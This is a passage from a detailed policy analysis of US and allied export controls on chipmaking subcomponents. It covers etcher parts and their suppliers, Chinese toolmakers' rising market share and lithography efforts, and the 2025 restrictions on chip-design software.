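MKS is especially strong in capacitance gauges, which measure pressure from the bending of a thin diaphragm and give the same reading for any gas at a given pressure. Inficon of Switzerland and Canon Anelva of Japan make alternatives. Optical sensors monitor the light from the plasma, which changes colour when the etch reaches a new material. Verity Instruments of Texas and Hamamatsu of Japan both make these sensors.

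The controllers contain ordinary chips that European and Japanese companies also sell, but many include field-programmable gate arrays, or FPGAs, whose circuits engineers can reconfigure with software. AMD and Altera, both American, dominate the market for the more powerful kinds. The Chinese companies Pango and Anlogic sell FPGAs too. A toolmaker could also redesign its controllers around ordinary processors, but it would have to rewrite and retest much of the software.

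### Ranking the parts

The table ranks the parts by how hard it would be to replace their American suppliers. The last column rates that difficulty for a Chinese toolmaker that has also lost Japanese, European and Korean suppliers. Both ratings are estimates based on how many companies make the part and how closely it has to fit the machine.

| Rank | Part | American suppliers | Other foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers | Difficulty without American suppliers | Difficulty without any foreign suppliers |
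|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FPGAs in the controllers | AMD, Altera | Few | Pango, Anlogic | High | High |
| 2 | Radio-frequency generators | MKS, Advanced Energy | Daihen, Kyosan, Trumpf, Comet, New Power Plasma | Hengyunchang | Medium to high | High |
| 3 | Matching networks | MKS, Advanced Energy | Daihen, Comet | Hengyunchang | Medium | High |
| 4 | Pressure and optical sensors | MKS, Verity | Inficon, Canon Anelva, Hamamatsu | Little public information | Medium | Unclear |
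| 5 | Flow controllers | MKS, Brooks | Horiba, Fujikin | Sevenstar | Low | Medium |
| 6 | Valves | MKS, Swagelok, Parker Hannifin | VAT, Fujikin | Kinglai | Low | Medium |
| 7 | Electrostatic chucks | Mostly toolmakers' own | Shinko, NGK, TOTO, MiCo | U-Precision | Low | High |
| 8 | Vacuum pumps | Few for etchers | Edwards, Ebara, Shimadzu, Pfeiffer, LOT Vacuum | KYKY | Low | Medium |

The chuck's two ratings differ more than those of any other subsystem. Losing American suppliers would hardly affect a Chinese toolmaker that buys its chucks in Japan, but losing its Japanese suppliers could stop it from making its best machines.

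Comparable market shares for these parts are not public. Some suppliers publish their own shares, but they define their markets differently, and a company that leads in generators overall may be weaker in generators for advanced etchers. Toolmakers also treat their supplier lists as trade secrets. Information on Chinese suppliers is the weakest, since the fact that a product exists is little evidence that a fab making advanced chips would accept it.

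### How long a new supplier takes

Suppliers don't publish qualification times for individual parts either, and the nearest evidence concerns whole machines. Samsung and SK Hynix began testing etchers from AMEC, a Shanghai toolmaker, for their Chinese factories about two years ago, according to unnamed people cited in The Standard's *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026). The companies had not decided whether to use them more widely. Samsung denied testing AMEC equipment for its Chinese factory, and SK Hynix declined to comment. Two years is not a good estimate for one part, because the reported tests were of complete machines and the companies had no urgent need to switch while they could still buy American ones.

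Engineers can calculate the minimum operating time needed to test a part's reliability. Suppose a toolmaker wants 95 percent confidence that a new generator runs for at least 10,000 hours on average between failures. If failures occur at a constant rate, it needs about 30,000 hours of operation without a failure. That takes about three and a half years in a single chamber but only about four months in ten chambers. A large toolmaker, or a Chinese one with a cooperative fab, can therefore qualify a part much sooner than a small company.

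Different parts also need different tests. A supplier can check a flow controller on a bench with a known gas, and can run a generator for months into a 50-ohm dummy load. A chuck has to be tested with real wafers and plasma, because tiny temperature differences show up only in the etched pattern. Fabs also want all their etch chambers to behave alike, so they may reject a good new generator if it makes one chamber behave differently from the rest.

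Part of this work is already done for established Japanese and European suppliers, whose products fabs have used for years. A Chinese toolmaker that replaces an MKS flow controller with one from Horiba mainly has to test how the controller works in its etcher. If it chooses a new Chinese supplier, it also has to test the controller itself.

### The subcommittee hearing

A House Foreign Affairs subcommittee held a hearing on chipmaking tools and their subcomponents on 20 November 2025. Its chairman, Bill Huizenga, said in his opening remarks that the United States and its allies were still providing the components China needs to build its own tools, and that China was stockpiling critical components while it could. The White House's AI Action Plan had recommended controls on advanced subcomponents that July.

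The hearing notice, House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Export Control Loopholes* (2025), lists McGuire, Dean Ball and Kevin Wolf as witnesses. Ball, who had helped draft the Action Plan, testified that governments often leave specialised components uncontrolled, which lets Chinese companies rebuild advanced machines themselves. Even some subcomponents of EUV lithography machines could still go to China.

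McGuire's testimony gave the most detail on parts. The Commerce Department had put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List, which blocked sales of American subcomponents to them. Allied governments had no similar restrictions, except on components specially designed for machines under their own China-wide export controls. Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of subsystems, and toolmakers often design machines to accept parts from competing vendors. McGuire called allied suppliers' freedom to sell to these Chinese toolmakers "a significant loophole".

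McGuire also testified that advanced machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron rely on subcomponents and other equipment that only American companies make. This and the point about competing vendors can both be true if they concern different parts, but McGuire didn't name the parts that only American companies make. The clearest example is ASML's EUV light source, which is made in California. In an etcher, the more powerful FPGAs come closest to being available only from American companies, while Japanese or European companies sell some version of almost everything else.

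McGuire proposed applying the footnote 5 version of the FDPR to every Chinese toolmaker and suspending the exemptions for Japan, the Netherlands and the other 31 countries until they match American controls. This would block allied components and put American component makers on equal terms with their rivals. Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025) quotes him as saying that the extraterritorial controls "would be nearly impossible for any company to design around".

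That claim holds better for some parts than others. A Japanese generator or flow controller contains chips, so BIS's test for machines would cover it, provided that BIS's footnote 5 list included such parts. A plain ceramic chuck contains no chip, and its maker may not need listed American equipment to produce it. BIS might therefore need the Japanese government to control exports of the chuck, the part Chinese toolmakers would struggle most to replace.

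McGuire's evidence that the December 2024 controls worked is also indirect. American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted Chinese fabs in the three months after the rule came out, but that is weak evidence of how a small Japanese parts supplier that sells mostly in China would respond.

Wolf, the former Commerce Department official who presented the satellite reforms in 2014, was more cautious. Citizen Portal's *Experts tell House panel export-control gaps let China build chipmaking capacity* (2025), an article generated by AI from the hearing, reports that he asked policymakers to define loopholes precisely and avoid undue harm to American industry. Medill on the Hill adds that he wanted BIS to hire more technical experts, Mandarin speakers and people with intelligence experience. They would have more to do if BIS controlled parts, because a flow controller that fits in a suitcase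 is easier to smuggle than an etcher that needs a crew to install it.

Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, warned that foreign governments could see new restrictions as restarting the trade war, and pointed to China's retaliation on rare earth exports. Etchers are exposed to such retaliation because toolmakers coat the inside of the chamber with yttrium compounds to protect it from the plasma, and most of the world's yttrium comes from China.

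### The House China committee's list

The House Select Committee on the CCP had recommended controls on components the previous month. It argued that toolmakers often buy half or more of their parts from outside vendors. Without those vendors, a Chinese toolmaker would have to develop many more parts before it could sell a machine.

The committee didn't publish a list of parts. It asked BIS to issue a proposed rule, invite the industry to say which components are crucial, and accept confidential answers because supply chain details are commercially sensitive. BIS would then update the list of crucial components every year. The committee also wanted BIS to apply the FDPR to all Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List.

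Consulting the industry would help, but the companies have different interests. Lam Research competes with Chinese etcher makers, so it gains if BIS puts many components on the list. MKS and Advanced Energy want to sell to those Chinese companies, so they have reason to stress that Daihen or Comet could take the orders. To judge these claims, BIS would need its own engineers, or at least a comparison of sales records and tests from several toolmakers.

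The committee argued for controlling nearly all chipmaking machines, warning that limited controls allow Chinese companies to replace foreign machines one type at a time while fabs keep running on the rest. A short list of controlled components would have the same weakness. A Chinese toolmaker could concentrate its engineers on generators while still buying Japanese chucks and Swiss valves, then move on to the next part when BIS added it. A complete list would make the toolmaker develop substitutes for all the parts at once, but would cost American and allied suppliers more sales.

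### Slower rivals or lost customers

The United States has aimed to block China's access to components since October 2022. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists cutting off Western components among the strategic goals of that year's controls, as a way to stop China from developing its own machines. The Taipei Times (2023) reported Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, as saying that the controls also covered components and that the American machines Chinese fabs already owned would break down at some point.

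Critics expect export controls to create the suppliers that replace American ones. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that broad, unilateral controls have "turbocharged" China's efforts to do without American toolmakers. In testimony on American chip strategy, Wessner argued that controls have limited force where competitors have substitutes or are quickly developing them, and may speed up that development. Both discuss the industry as a whole, so applying their argument to individual parts is an inference.

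A third CSIS paper, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, gives evidence against the claim that controls alone produce Chinese substitutes. China's campaign to make its own equipment began before the controls, and Chinese toolmakers progressed most in areas without them. This doesn't settle whether controls speed up the switch, because the uncontrolled areas may also have been the easiest to make progress in.

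For components, the disagreement depends largely on who else sells the part. The earlier formula shows why when applied to an example with invented market shares. American companies supply 60 percent of the generators that Chinese toolmakers buy, other foreign companies 30 percent and Chinese companies 10 percent. For flow controllers, the shares are 25, 65 and 10 percent, respectively. The example assumes an elasticity of substitution of 2 for both parts.

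| | American controls alone | American and allied controls |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of generators | 2.5 times as high | 10 times as high |
| Cost of flow controllers | 1.3 times as high | 10 times as high |

If each part makes up 5 percent of an etcher's cost, an American control on generators raises the machine's cost by 7.5 percent and one on flow controllers by less than 2 percent. A joint control with the allies raises it by 45 percent for either part. Once the allies join, the increase depends only on how much Chinese companies can supply, not on the American share.

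Khan (2021) concluded in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* that governments should avoid unilateral controls when alternative suppliers exist. By that standard, the critics are right about flow controllers, valves and pumps. Horiba, VAT and Edwards already have the products and the reputation, so an American ban mostly moves orders to them. It barely delays Chinese toolmakers, and MKS and Brooks lose customers who may not return. An American ban on chucks would have little effect because so few independent American suppliers make them.

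The case for controls is stronger for FPGAs, generators and advanced pressure gauges, where American companies have more of the experience. In practice, though, FPGAs are hard to control because they are small and distributors sell them everywhere. Controls on generators probably work at first but lose their effect later. A Chinese toolmaker that loses MKS and Advanced Energy as suppliers needs time to redesign its power system around Daihen or Comet, or to help a Chinese supplier improve. After qualifying the replacement, it has little reason to switch back.

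MKS and Advanced Energy both manufacture in Asia, so BIS may need the FDPR or the de minimis rule to control even the products these American companies make there. McGuire testified that BIS created the 2024 versions of the FDPR for equipment after finding that overseas subsidiaries of American and allied companies were selling machines to listed fabs without licences.

In a letter reported by India Weekly, the chairmen of the Select Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee later asked the administration for broader countrywide controls on all the equipment and subcomponents that China cannot make itself. This test would cover the best chucks and generators and exclude many valves, whatever their country of origin. The MATCH Act would write a list of key components into law. To apply the lawmakers' test, BIS would have to know whether Hengyunchang's generators work well enough in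 an advanced etcher. The Chinese toolmakers and fabs that use them are best placed to judge.

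## Chinese toolmakers and the replacement of foreign machines

Controls on parts work only while Chinese toolmakers need foreign suppliers. If a Chinese fab ran on Chinese machines built from Chinese parts, the United States would have no supplies left to withhold from it. The FDPR might still legally cover those machines, because a chip in a controller could come from a production line that uses an American tool. But neither the fab nor the toolmaker would lose American supplies by ignoring the rule.

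Chinese fabs are much closer to replacing foreign etchers than foreign lithography machines. But a Chinese machine may itself contain foreign parts, in which case the fab that buys it still depends indirectly on foreign suppliers.

### YMTC's campaign to remove American inputs

Yangtze Memory Technologies Corporation (YMTC) makes flash memory, the chips that store data in phones and computers. In 2019 it began a campaign to remove American inputs. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full-time, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in a CSIS paper on allied export controls. YMTC also formed partnerships with several Chinese toolmakers.

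No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, and the broad controls on Chinese chipmaking came only in October 2022. But the company had reason to expect them. In April 2018 the United States had restricted sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. That October BIS put Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese memory chipmaker, on the Entity List, a case described in *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024). BIS added Huawei to the list in May 2019.

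Removing American inputs is easier than removing all foreign ones, and other Chinese fabs seem to have made the same choice. At the research firm Bernstein, Lin, Rasgon and colleagues (2026), in *China Semicap*, conclude that the fabs' priority was to drop American suppliers rather than to buy only Chinese machines. They support this with the growth of foreign toolmakers' revenue in China:

| Toolmaker | Yearly growth in China, 2018–2024 | 2024 revenue as a multiple of 2018 | Change in 2025 |
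|---|---|---|---|
| ASML (Netherlands) | 32% | 5.3 | Down by less than 10% |
| KLA (United States) | 28% | 4.4 | Down by less than 10% |
| Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 25% | 3.8 | Down 20% |
| Lam Research (United States) | 15% | 2.3 | Up 36% |
| Applied Materials (United States) | 12% | 2.0 | Down 12% |

Tokyo Electron, Lam Research and Applied Materials compete in etching and deposition. Tokyo Electron, which is Japanese, grew fastest of the three, perhaps partly because its coating machines have no close rival. KLA is American but grew even faster, because Chinese fabs had few other sources of inspection machines and bought early in case they lost access. Lam's rise in 2025 also suggests that fabs will return to an American supplier if its machines are good enough. Lin and colleagues attribute that rise to more spending on advanced processors, where Lam has a larger share and most etchers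 are still legal to sell.

Industry sources told CSIS that some Chinese fabs also require foreign suppliers to remove US citizens from the supply chain and to ship from outside the United States. The three largest American toolmakers' sales in China rose from 1.1 times the value of all American exports of such machines to China in 2016 to 3.1 times in 2024, which implies that roughly a third of the machines they sold there in 2024 shipped from the United States. A control that covered only American exports would have missed the rest, so the FDPR now matters for American toolmakers as well as foreign ones.

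### Estimates of the Chinese share

CSIS calculated that Chinese toolmakers supplied 3.2 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment by value in 2023, and 9.6 percent of what customers in China bought. Bernstein put their share of purchases in China at 15 percent. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026) gives figures for several years, starting at 8 percent in 2021.

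The highest figures for domestic adoption of chip equipment come from the China Semiconductor Industry Association, which reported 35 percent for 2025 against a target of 30 percent. TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) took the number from a Taiwanese newspaper, which got it from the Chinese site Jiemian News. Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026) cites a Deloitte China white paper, which may use the same data.

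| Estimate by | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | | 9.6% | | |
| Bernstein | | 15% | 16% | 21% |
| Yole Group | 8% | | | 23.2% |
| China Semiconductor Industry Association | | | 25% | 35% |

Price differences could explain part of the gap for 2025. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights says Chinese machines cost 20 to 30 percent less than comparable foreign ones. If Chinese companies had 21 percent of sales by value and charged 25 percent less, they would have sold about 26 percent of the machines. Leaving out lithography would also raise the Chinese share considerably. Deutsche Bank expects Naura, AMEC, Piotech and ACM Research together to take 25 to 30 percent of a $28 billion Chinese market in 2026, but thinks the Chinese share could approach 40 percent if lithography and measurement machines are excluded.

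The share is rising by any of these estimates. Yole Group expects it to reach 39 percent by 2030, a gain of about 3 points a year, down from nearly 4 a year since 2021.

Chinese fabs don't choose their equipment freely, however. Beijing reportedly approves a chipmaker's expansion only if at least half of the new equipment comes from Chinese companies, according to van Gerven (2026) in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*. TrendForce also reports a goal of 70 percent by 2027 for older manufacturing processes. The actual share by value is well below half, so officials must be allowing exceptions, or fabs must be counting the number of machines rather than their value.

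### From etching to inspection

Lin and colleagues break their 2025 estimate down by type of machine. The last column of the table below applies the earlier cost formula, with an elasticity of 2, to a complete loss of foreign machines of each type.

| Type of machine | Chinese share in China | Growth in Chinese toolmakers' sales, 2025 | Increase in cost without foreign machines |
|---|---|---|---|
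| Etching | 31% | 37% | 3.2 times |
| Deposition | 27% | 67% | 3.7 times |
| Doping (adding impurities that change how silicon conducts) | 13% | 86% | 7.7 times |
| Inspection and measurement | 10% | 63% | 10 times |

Chinese toolmakers have their lowest shares in lithography machines and in machines that coat and develop wafers, and they made little progress in either in 2025. A fab needs every type of machine, so the average Chinese share of 21 percent makes Chinese fabs look less vulnerable than they are.

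Naura and AMEC account for 48 and 47 percent of Chinese companies' etcher sales, which gives each about 15 percent of the whole Chinese etcher market. Naura also has 65 percent of Chinese companies' deposition sales. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tracks Chinese toolmakers' shares of the world market using revenue that companies reported to TechInsights. Between 2019 and 2024, Naura and AMEC each gained 4 to 5 percentage points in etching and reached about 5 percent. Naura went from 1 to 10 percent in physical vapour deposition, which coats wafers with metal and other films. Piotech gained 4 points in chemical vapour deposition, almost all in the last two years.

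Chinese toolmakers have made much smaller gains in the most demanding work. In atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time, Chinese companies had less than 1 percent of the world market in 2024. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) reports that leading Chinese toolmakers have early machines capable of 7-nanometre production but lack the close feedback from fabs that they need to get good yields.

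China's market share looks strongest in some parts of cleaning. CSET puts China level with Japan at 35 percent of the world market for dry stripping, which uses a plasma to remove leftover light-sensitive coating. But that market was worth about $300 million in 2024, compared with $18.5 billion for dry etching, so China's 11 percent share of etching brought in about twenty times as much revenue as its share of dry stripping. The largest seller of dry strippers is Mattson, a US-based company that Beijing E-Town bought in 2016. Machines that Mattson makes in the United States are subject to American rules regardless of who owns the company. Sales of other Chinese cleaning machines also seem to have slowed, since Lin and colleagues found growth of only 8 percent across the whole category in 2025.

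Polishing machines, which flatten the wafer between steps, are a better example of replacement. China's share of the world market has risen 8 percentage points since 2019, and nearly all of that gain came from Hwatsing, a company in Tianjin. SMIC, YMTC and other large Chinese chipmakers use Hwatsing's machines, and their engineers' experience helps the company improve them. American companies still have 60 percent of the market.

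### AMEC etchers for Korean-owned fabs

AMEC's own figures suggest it has moved well beyond prototypes. According to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026), the company had more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines by the end of June 2026. A machine can have several chambers, so the number of machines is smaller.

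Reuters reported in August 2026, citing three unnamed people, that Samsung and SK Hynix were running tests for their Chinese factories. These tests would be harder to pass. Samsung denies its part of the report, and SK Hynix has not confirmed its part.

Reuters' sources said both companies fear that Washington will restrict servicing and repairs next, and want Chinese suppliers in reserve to keep existing lines running. That motive is plausible. In China, both rely heavily on etchers from Lam Research and Applied Materials. In 2025 the United States withdrew the companies' standing permission to import American machines and replaced it with a licence for 2026 alone.

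A reserve supplier can weaken the American threat even if it never gets a large order. If SK Hynix has already qualified an AMEC etcher, losing Lam's service might set it back months instead of years. But AMEC has a smaller service network than Lam, and Korean managers may hesitate to put Chinese machines in their factories at home because of concerns about security and intellectual property.

### China's own lithography machines

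The Chinese government's 2015 roadmap called for domestic immersion lithography machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. China reportedly began producing immersion machines in July 2026. The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), a Reuters story, names the producer as Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai.

| Machine | Stage in 2026 | What remains |
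|---|---|---|
| Yuliangsheng's immersion machine | Under test at SMIC and on Huawei's own lines | Years of checking and adjustment to match ASML's productivity |
| Immersion machine from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) | Under verification for 28-nanometre chips | Proof that it can run in a working fab |
| Aishengna's immersion machine | Early production, with about 5 planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027 | Further testing, and far from matching ASML |
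| EUV prototype | Built by December 2025 | Years from production |

The three immersion projects probably overlap, so adding them together would overstate China's output. Aishengna has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and it shares an address with Yuliangsheng.

Reuters' source called Aishengna's work mass production, but five machines a year is closer to a pilot run. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes a move towards limited commercial deployment. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei sfida ASML*, an Italian account of a Financial Times investigation, mentions a plan for 12 machines by the end of 2026, which may cover a wider range of machines than Aishengna's five.

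A lithography machine can pass an early test by printing a sharp pattern on a few wafers, but volume production requires it to print hundreds of wafers an hour for months and align each exposure with the last. Alignment matters even more for Yuliangsheng's 28-nanometre machine, because SMIC wants to use it to make 7-nanometre chips with multi-patterning, which builds a single layer from several exposures. Suppose a Chinese machine prints 100 wafers an hour and works half the time, while ASML's prints 275 and works 90 percent of the time. Twenty Chinese machines would then do the work of about four from ASML, compared with the roughly 90 that Chinese fabs imported in each of 2024 and 2025.

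The Yuliangsheng machine's projection lenses also came from the German company Zeiss, according to anonymous sources in a September 2026 Financial Times report summarised in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry sources suggested that Yuliangsheng could have found the lenses on China's second-hand market, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026). If the lenses come from old ASML machines, each new Chinese machine uses up an old one, so the supply of old lenses limits how many Yuliangsheng can build.

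According to the same Financial Times report, Huawei is coordinating the effort to replace such parts. Its investment arm, Hubble, has invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which is developing lenses, and Beijing RSLaser, which is developing lasers with SMEE. The lenses are probably years from production, and RSLaser still has to keep its lasers stable through continuous shifts. Huawei also helps get unfinished machines into fabs. Yuliangsheng came out of SiCarrier, a toolmaker that the Financial Times has linked closely to Huawei, although Huawei denies any affiliation.

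Lin, of Bernstein, told the Financial Times that Huawei was acting as a project manager for thousands of vendors and customers. A company that makes chips, funds suppliers and can persuade SMIC to test an unproven machine may solve a problem that individual startups could not. The main Chinese fabs do not yet rely on Huawei's effort. SMIC still uses ASML machines for volume production, and the memory makers YMTC and CXMT have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion.

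### Foreign parts and spare parts

Until October 2022, American companies could generally sell critical subsystems and expert advice to Chinese toolmakers, which helped the toolmakers grow. Many Japanese and European suppliers can still do so.

Market shares don't reflect Chinese toolmakers' dependence on foreign parts, because they count the whole price of a Chinese machine as Chinese. If foreign parts made up 30 percent of the value of Chinese machines, a 21 percent market share would include Chinese work worth only about 15 percent of the market. The 30 percent is hypothetical, because Chinese toolmakers reveal little about their suppliers. The foreign share could be falling fast for flow controllers and hardly at all for chucks.

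Chinese companies have protected themselves with stockpiles. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese chipmakers would probably soon buy less, because they were struggling to absorb the machines and spares they already had. A Lam Research executive described similar stockpiling that August. CSIS concludes that many machines had not yet been installed.

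Spare parts keep old machines running, but a growing toolmaker uses up its stock of parts faster. If a Chinese maker of etching machines had two years' supply of Japanese chucks at today's output, and output grew by 37 percent a year, the chucks would run out after about a year and a half. Rapid growth therefore makes a toolmaker more exposed to a new control on parts until it has a Chinese supplier.

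### Did export controls cause the growth?

Gregory Allen argues in the CSIS paper that China's self-sufficiency policy and its toolmakers' growth both came before the main controls. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in chips, and the 2015 roadmap aimed for half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips to be Chinese before 2020. The state's chip investment fund bought into AMEC in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast from 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021.

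Allen suggests that the ambition and the money were already close to their limits by 2022, when controls made foreign help harder to get. His other explanation for the slowdown is that fabs spent their budgets stockpiling foreign machines. He accepts that the data can't show which is right.

His other comparison is with solar cells and electric cars. The United States put no export controls on equipment for making solar cells, yet Chinese companies came to dominate both the cells and the equipment. So Chinese toolmakers can succeed without export controls pushing them. The comparison is less informative about chip equipment, where foreign companies are much stronger and a Chinese fab that can buy their machines risks expensive wafers by trying a local one.

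The timing is also less clear than Allen's account implies. Naura received state support in 2021, before the October 2022 controls but after the US acted against ZTE, Huawei and SMIC. YMTC acted before any control applied to it, but because it feared one. Allen uses this case to show that the early controls made Chinese companies more eager to replace American machines, so he and his critics disagree mainly about whether that eagerness produced better machines.

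CSET thinks that export controls have almost certainly raised demand for Chinese machines. Lin also expects Chinese lithography to progress faster than outsiders assume if controls push Chinese fabs to test more local machines, because of the learning effect described earlier.

Chinese toolmakers have done best in etching, where most foreign machines are still available, and worst in lithography, where controls are strictest. Much of that difference probably reflects how hard each type of machine is to make, but it doesn't support a simple version of the critics' claim that controls speed up the replacement of foreign machines. Inspection machines fit the claim better. BIS tightened controls on them in December 2024, and Chinese companies' sales of them rose by 63 percent in 2025, although from a small base and while Beijing was also pushing fabs to buy Chinese machines.

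The Chinese share can also rise because fabs buy fewer foreign machines, even if Chinese machines don't improve. Suppose fabs spent $16 billion on Chinese machines and $84 billion on foreign ones in 2024, to match Bernstein's 16 percent. If foreign purchases fell by 10 percent in 2025 and Chinese sales stayed the same, the Chinese share would rise to 17.5 percent. To reach 21 percent, Chinese sales would also have to grow by about a quarter. Stockpiling of foreign machines lowered the Chinese share before 2025, and the share rose when the stockpiling ended.

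### What customers and suppliers did after controls

To study what happened when BIS listed a Chinese company, Crosignani and colleagues matched 732 Chinese organisations on three BIS lists with records of who supplied whom. They compared American companies that had a listed Chinese customer with American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before the listing to three years after.

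The affected American companies also pulled back from Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. They ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with these customers than the comparison group did, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones in China. They found no replacement customers at home or in allied countries within three years. Their revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent, but their capital investment did not fall significantly.

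The suppliers' share prices fell 2.5 percent relative to the market within 20 trading days of a listing, an average loss of $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion across 156 companies. These losses reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong. For their estimates of revenue and jobs, the economists counted a listing only if the supplier's shares had reacted noticeably, which could tilt the results towards the companies that suffered most. They report similar but less precise results without that filter.

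Listed Chinese companies adjusted faster. They formed more relationships with Chinese suppliers, enough to keep their total number of suppliers about the same. Their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more revenue, especially those based in countries allied with Washington. ASML is one example. The data count supplier relationships but don't measure the quality of the goods, so a new Chinese supplier in the records might sell much worse machines than the American supplier it replaced.

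Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the study, later made the case against controls in a debate with CSIS. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* accepts that controls cost American companies sales and profits, but argues that their position relative to foreign rivals matters more, and that effective controls must also block non-American sources. The study's finding about allied suppliers supports this last point, since the FDPR is meant to stop those suppliers from filling the gap left by American companies. American exporters also have more at stake than before, since the share of American exports under control doubled between 2010 and 2024, according to *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau.

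In 2007 BIS restricted exports to China of certain civilian goods with military uses. It had proposed to cover 77 categories but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines the rule's effect on innovation by comparing Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

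The restricted group's imports of these goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent, and its imports from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so other countries filled only part of the gap. The group's research spending rose by 49 percent and its patent applications by 41 percent. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies.

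These effects are large, but the groups compared were not chosen at random. BIS lifted controls on some goods partly because China could buy them elsewhere, so companies in the restricted group may have had more need to invent substitutes. The suppliers had very few patents to begin with, and their chance of filing any related patent rose by only 4.4 percentage points. A company that files a patent may also still be far from making a machine that a fab will accept.

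A company on the US Entity List can shrink even if it does more research. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, followed 149 listed Chinese companies using financial data from 2012 to 2024. Compared with similar unlisted companies, their revenue fell by 58 percent, their employment by 33 percent and their assets by 36 percent. Their solvency did not change significantly, so most seem to have survived at a smaller size. The study couldn't determine whether companies had moved business to new affiliates, which would make the losses look larger than they were.

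Chinese toolmakers may not follow this average, because BIS has also restricted many of their customers. Hwatsing lost access to American parts when BIS listed it in December 2024, but Chinese fabs that can't buy American polishing machines have more reason to buy from Hwatsing. Albertson and colleagues include a company only if they have at least three years of data after its listing, so their method can't be used to test this on the toolmakers listed that December until their 2027 accounts are out.

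## American chip-design software, cut off and restored in 2025

Chinese chip designers depend on foreign suppliers at least as much as Chinese fabs do. Almost every designer of advanced chips uses electronic design automation (EDA) software from one of three companies. Synopsys and Cadence are based in California. The third, Siemens EDA, belongs to the German group Siemens but grew out of Mentor Graphics, an American company that Siemens bought. In May 2025 BIS stopped all three from selling to China without a licence, and in July it lifted the restriction.

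### From specification to layout

An advanced processor has billions of transistors, far too many for people to draw by hand. For a digital chip, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers write code that describes what the chip should do, and simulation software tests the code.
2. Synthesis software turns the code into a network of logic gates.
3. Place-and-route software gives each gate a position and draws the wires between them.
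4. Sign-off software calculates signal delays and power supply in the finished layout, and checks the layout against the foundry's rules.
5. Mask-correction software distorts the shapes on the mask in advance, so that the light prints the intended pattern.

Analog chips, which handle continuous signals such as sound or radio waves, need different tools and more manual work.

Designers trust this software only after long use. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese university builds 3D chip design tool tailored to Huawei's ‘LogicFolding’ architecture* describes years of development, close work with foundries and thousands of designs sent for manufacture. It gives Synopsys 31 percent of the world market, Cadence 30 percent and Siemens 13 percent.

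Customers spent $3.26 billion on EDA software in the second quarter of 2026, according to ESD Alliance's *Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.7 Billion in Revenue in Q2 2026* (2026). That is about $13 billion a year, less than 1% of the $1.655 trillion in chip sales that the statistics body WSTS forecasts for 2026. Losing access to the software can stop chip sales worth far more than the software itself.

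### The design file as an American product

Electronic design automation (EDA) software leaves nothing in the finished chip that a teardown could find, but it can still bring the chip under the FDPR. The software's direct product is a design file. A BIS order against Cadence lists design software and technology under codes 3D991 and 3E991, along with some items too ordinary to have a code. Both codes appear in the versions of the rule for Huawei, for Chinese AI and supercomputing organisations, and for advanced computing chips.

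The rule can extend from design software to the chip in two steps. If a listed company is involved, the design file is subject to US control because American software produced it. The chip is then a direct product of a controlled design. In *General Prohibition No. 3*, BIS counts "a semiconductor design" as a foreign-made item and also covers goods made with foreign technology that is itself under US control through the FDPR.

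If Huawei designs a chip in Shanghai with software from Cadence, an American company, a foreign fab may need an American licence to make it, even if the fab uses only Japanese and European machines and no American materials.

The second step is disputable, as the Semiconductor Industry Association's 2020 objection about masks showed. BIS has little need to settle the dispute as long as nearly all fabs use American machines, which bring the chip under the rule anyway. For advanced AI chips, BIS also controls the file itself. The advanced computing version of the rule covers technology that a company headquartered in China develops for making a mask or wafer, so a Chinese company's own design can be under US control when a foundry abroad receives it.

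### The letters of May 2025

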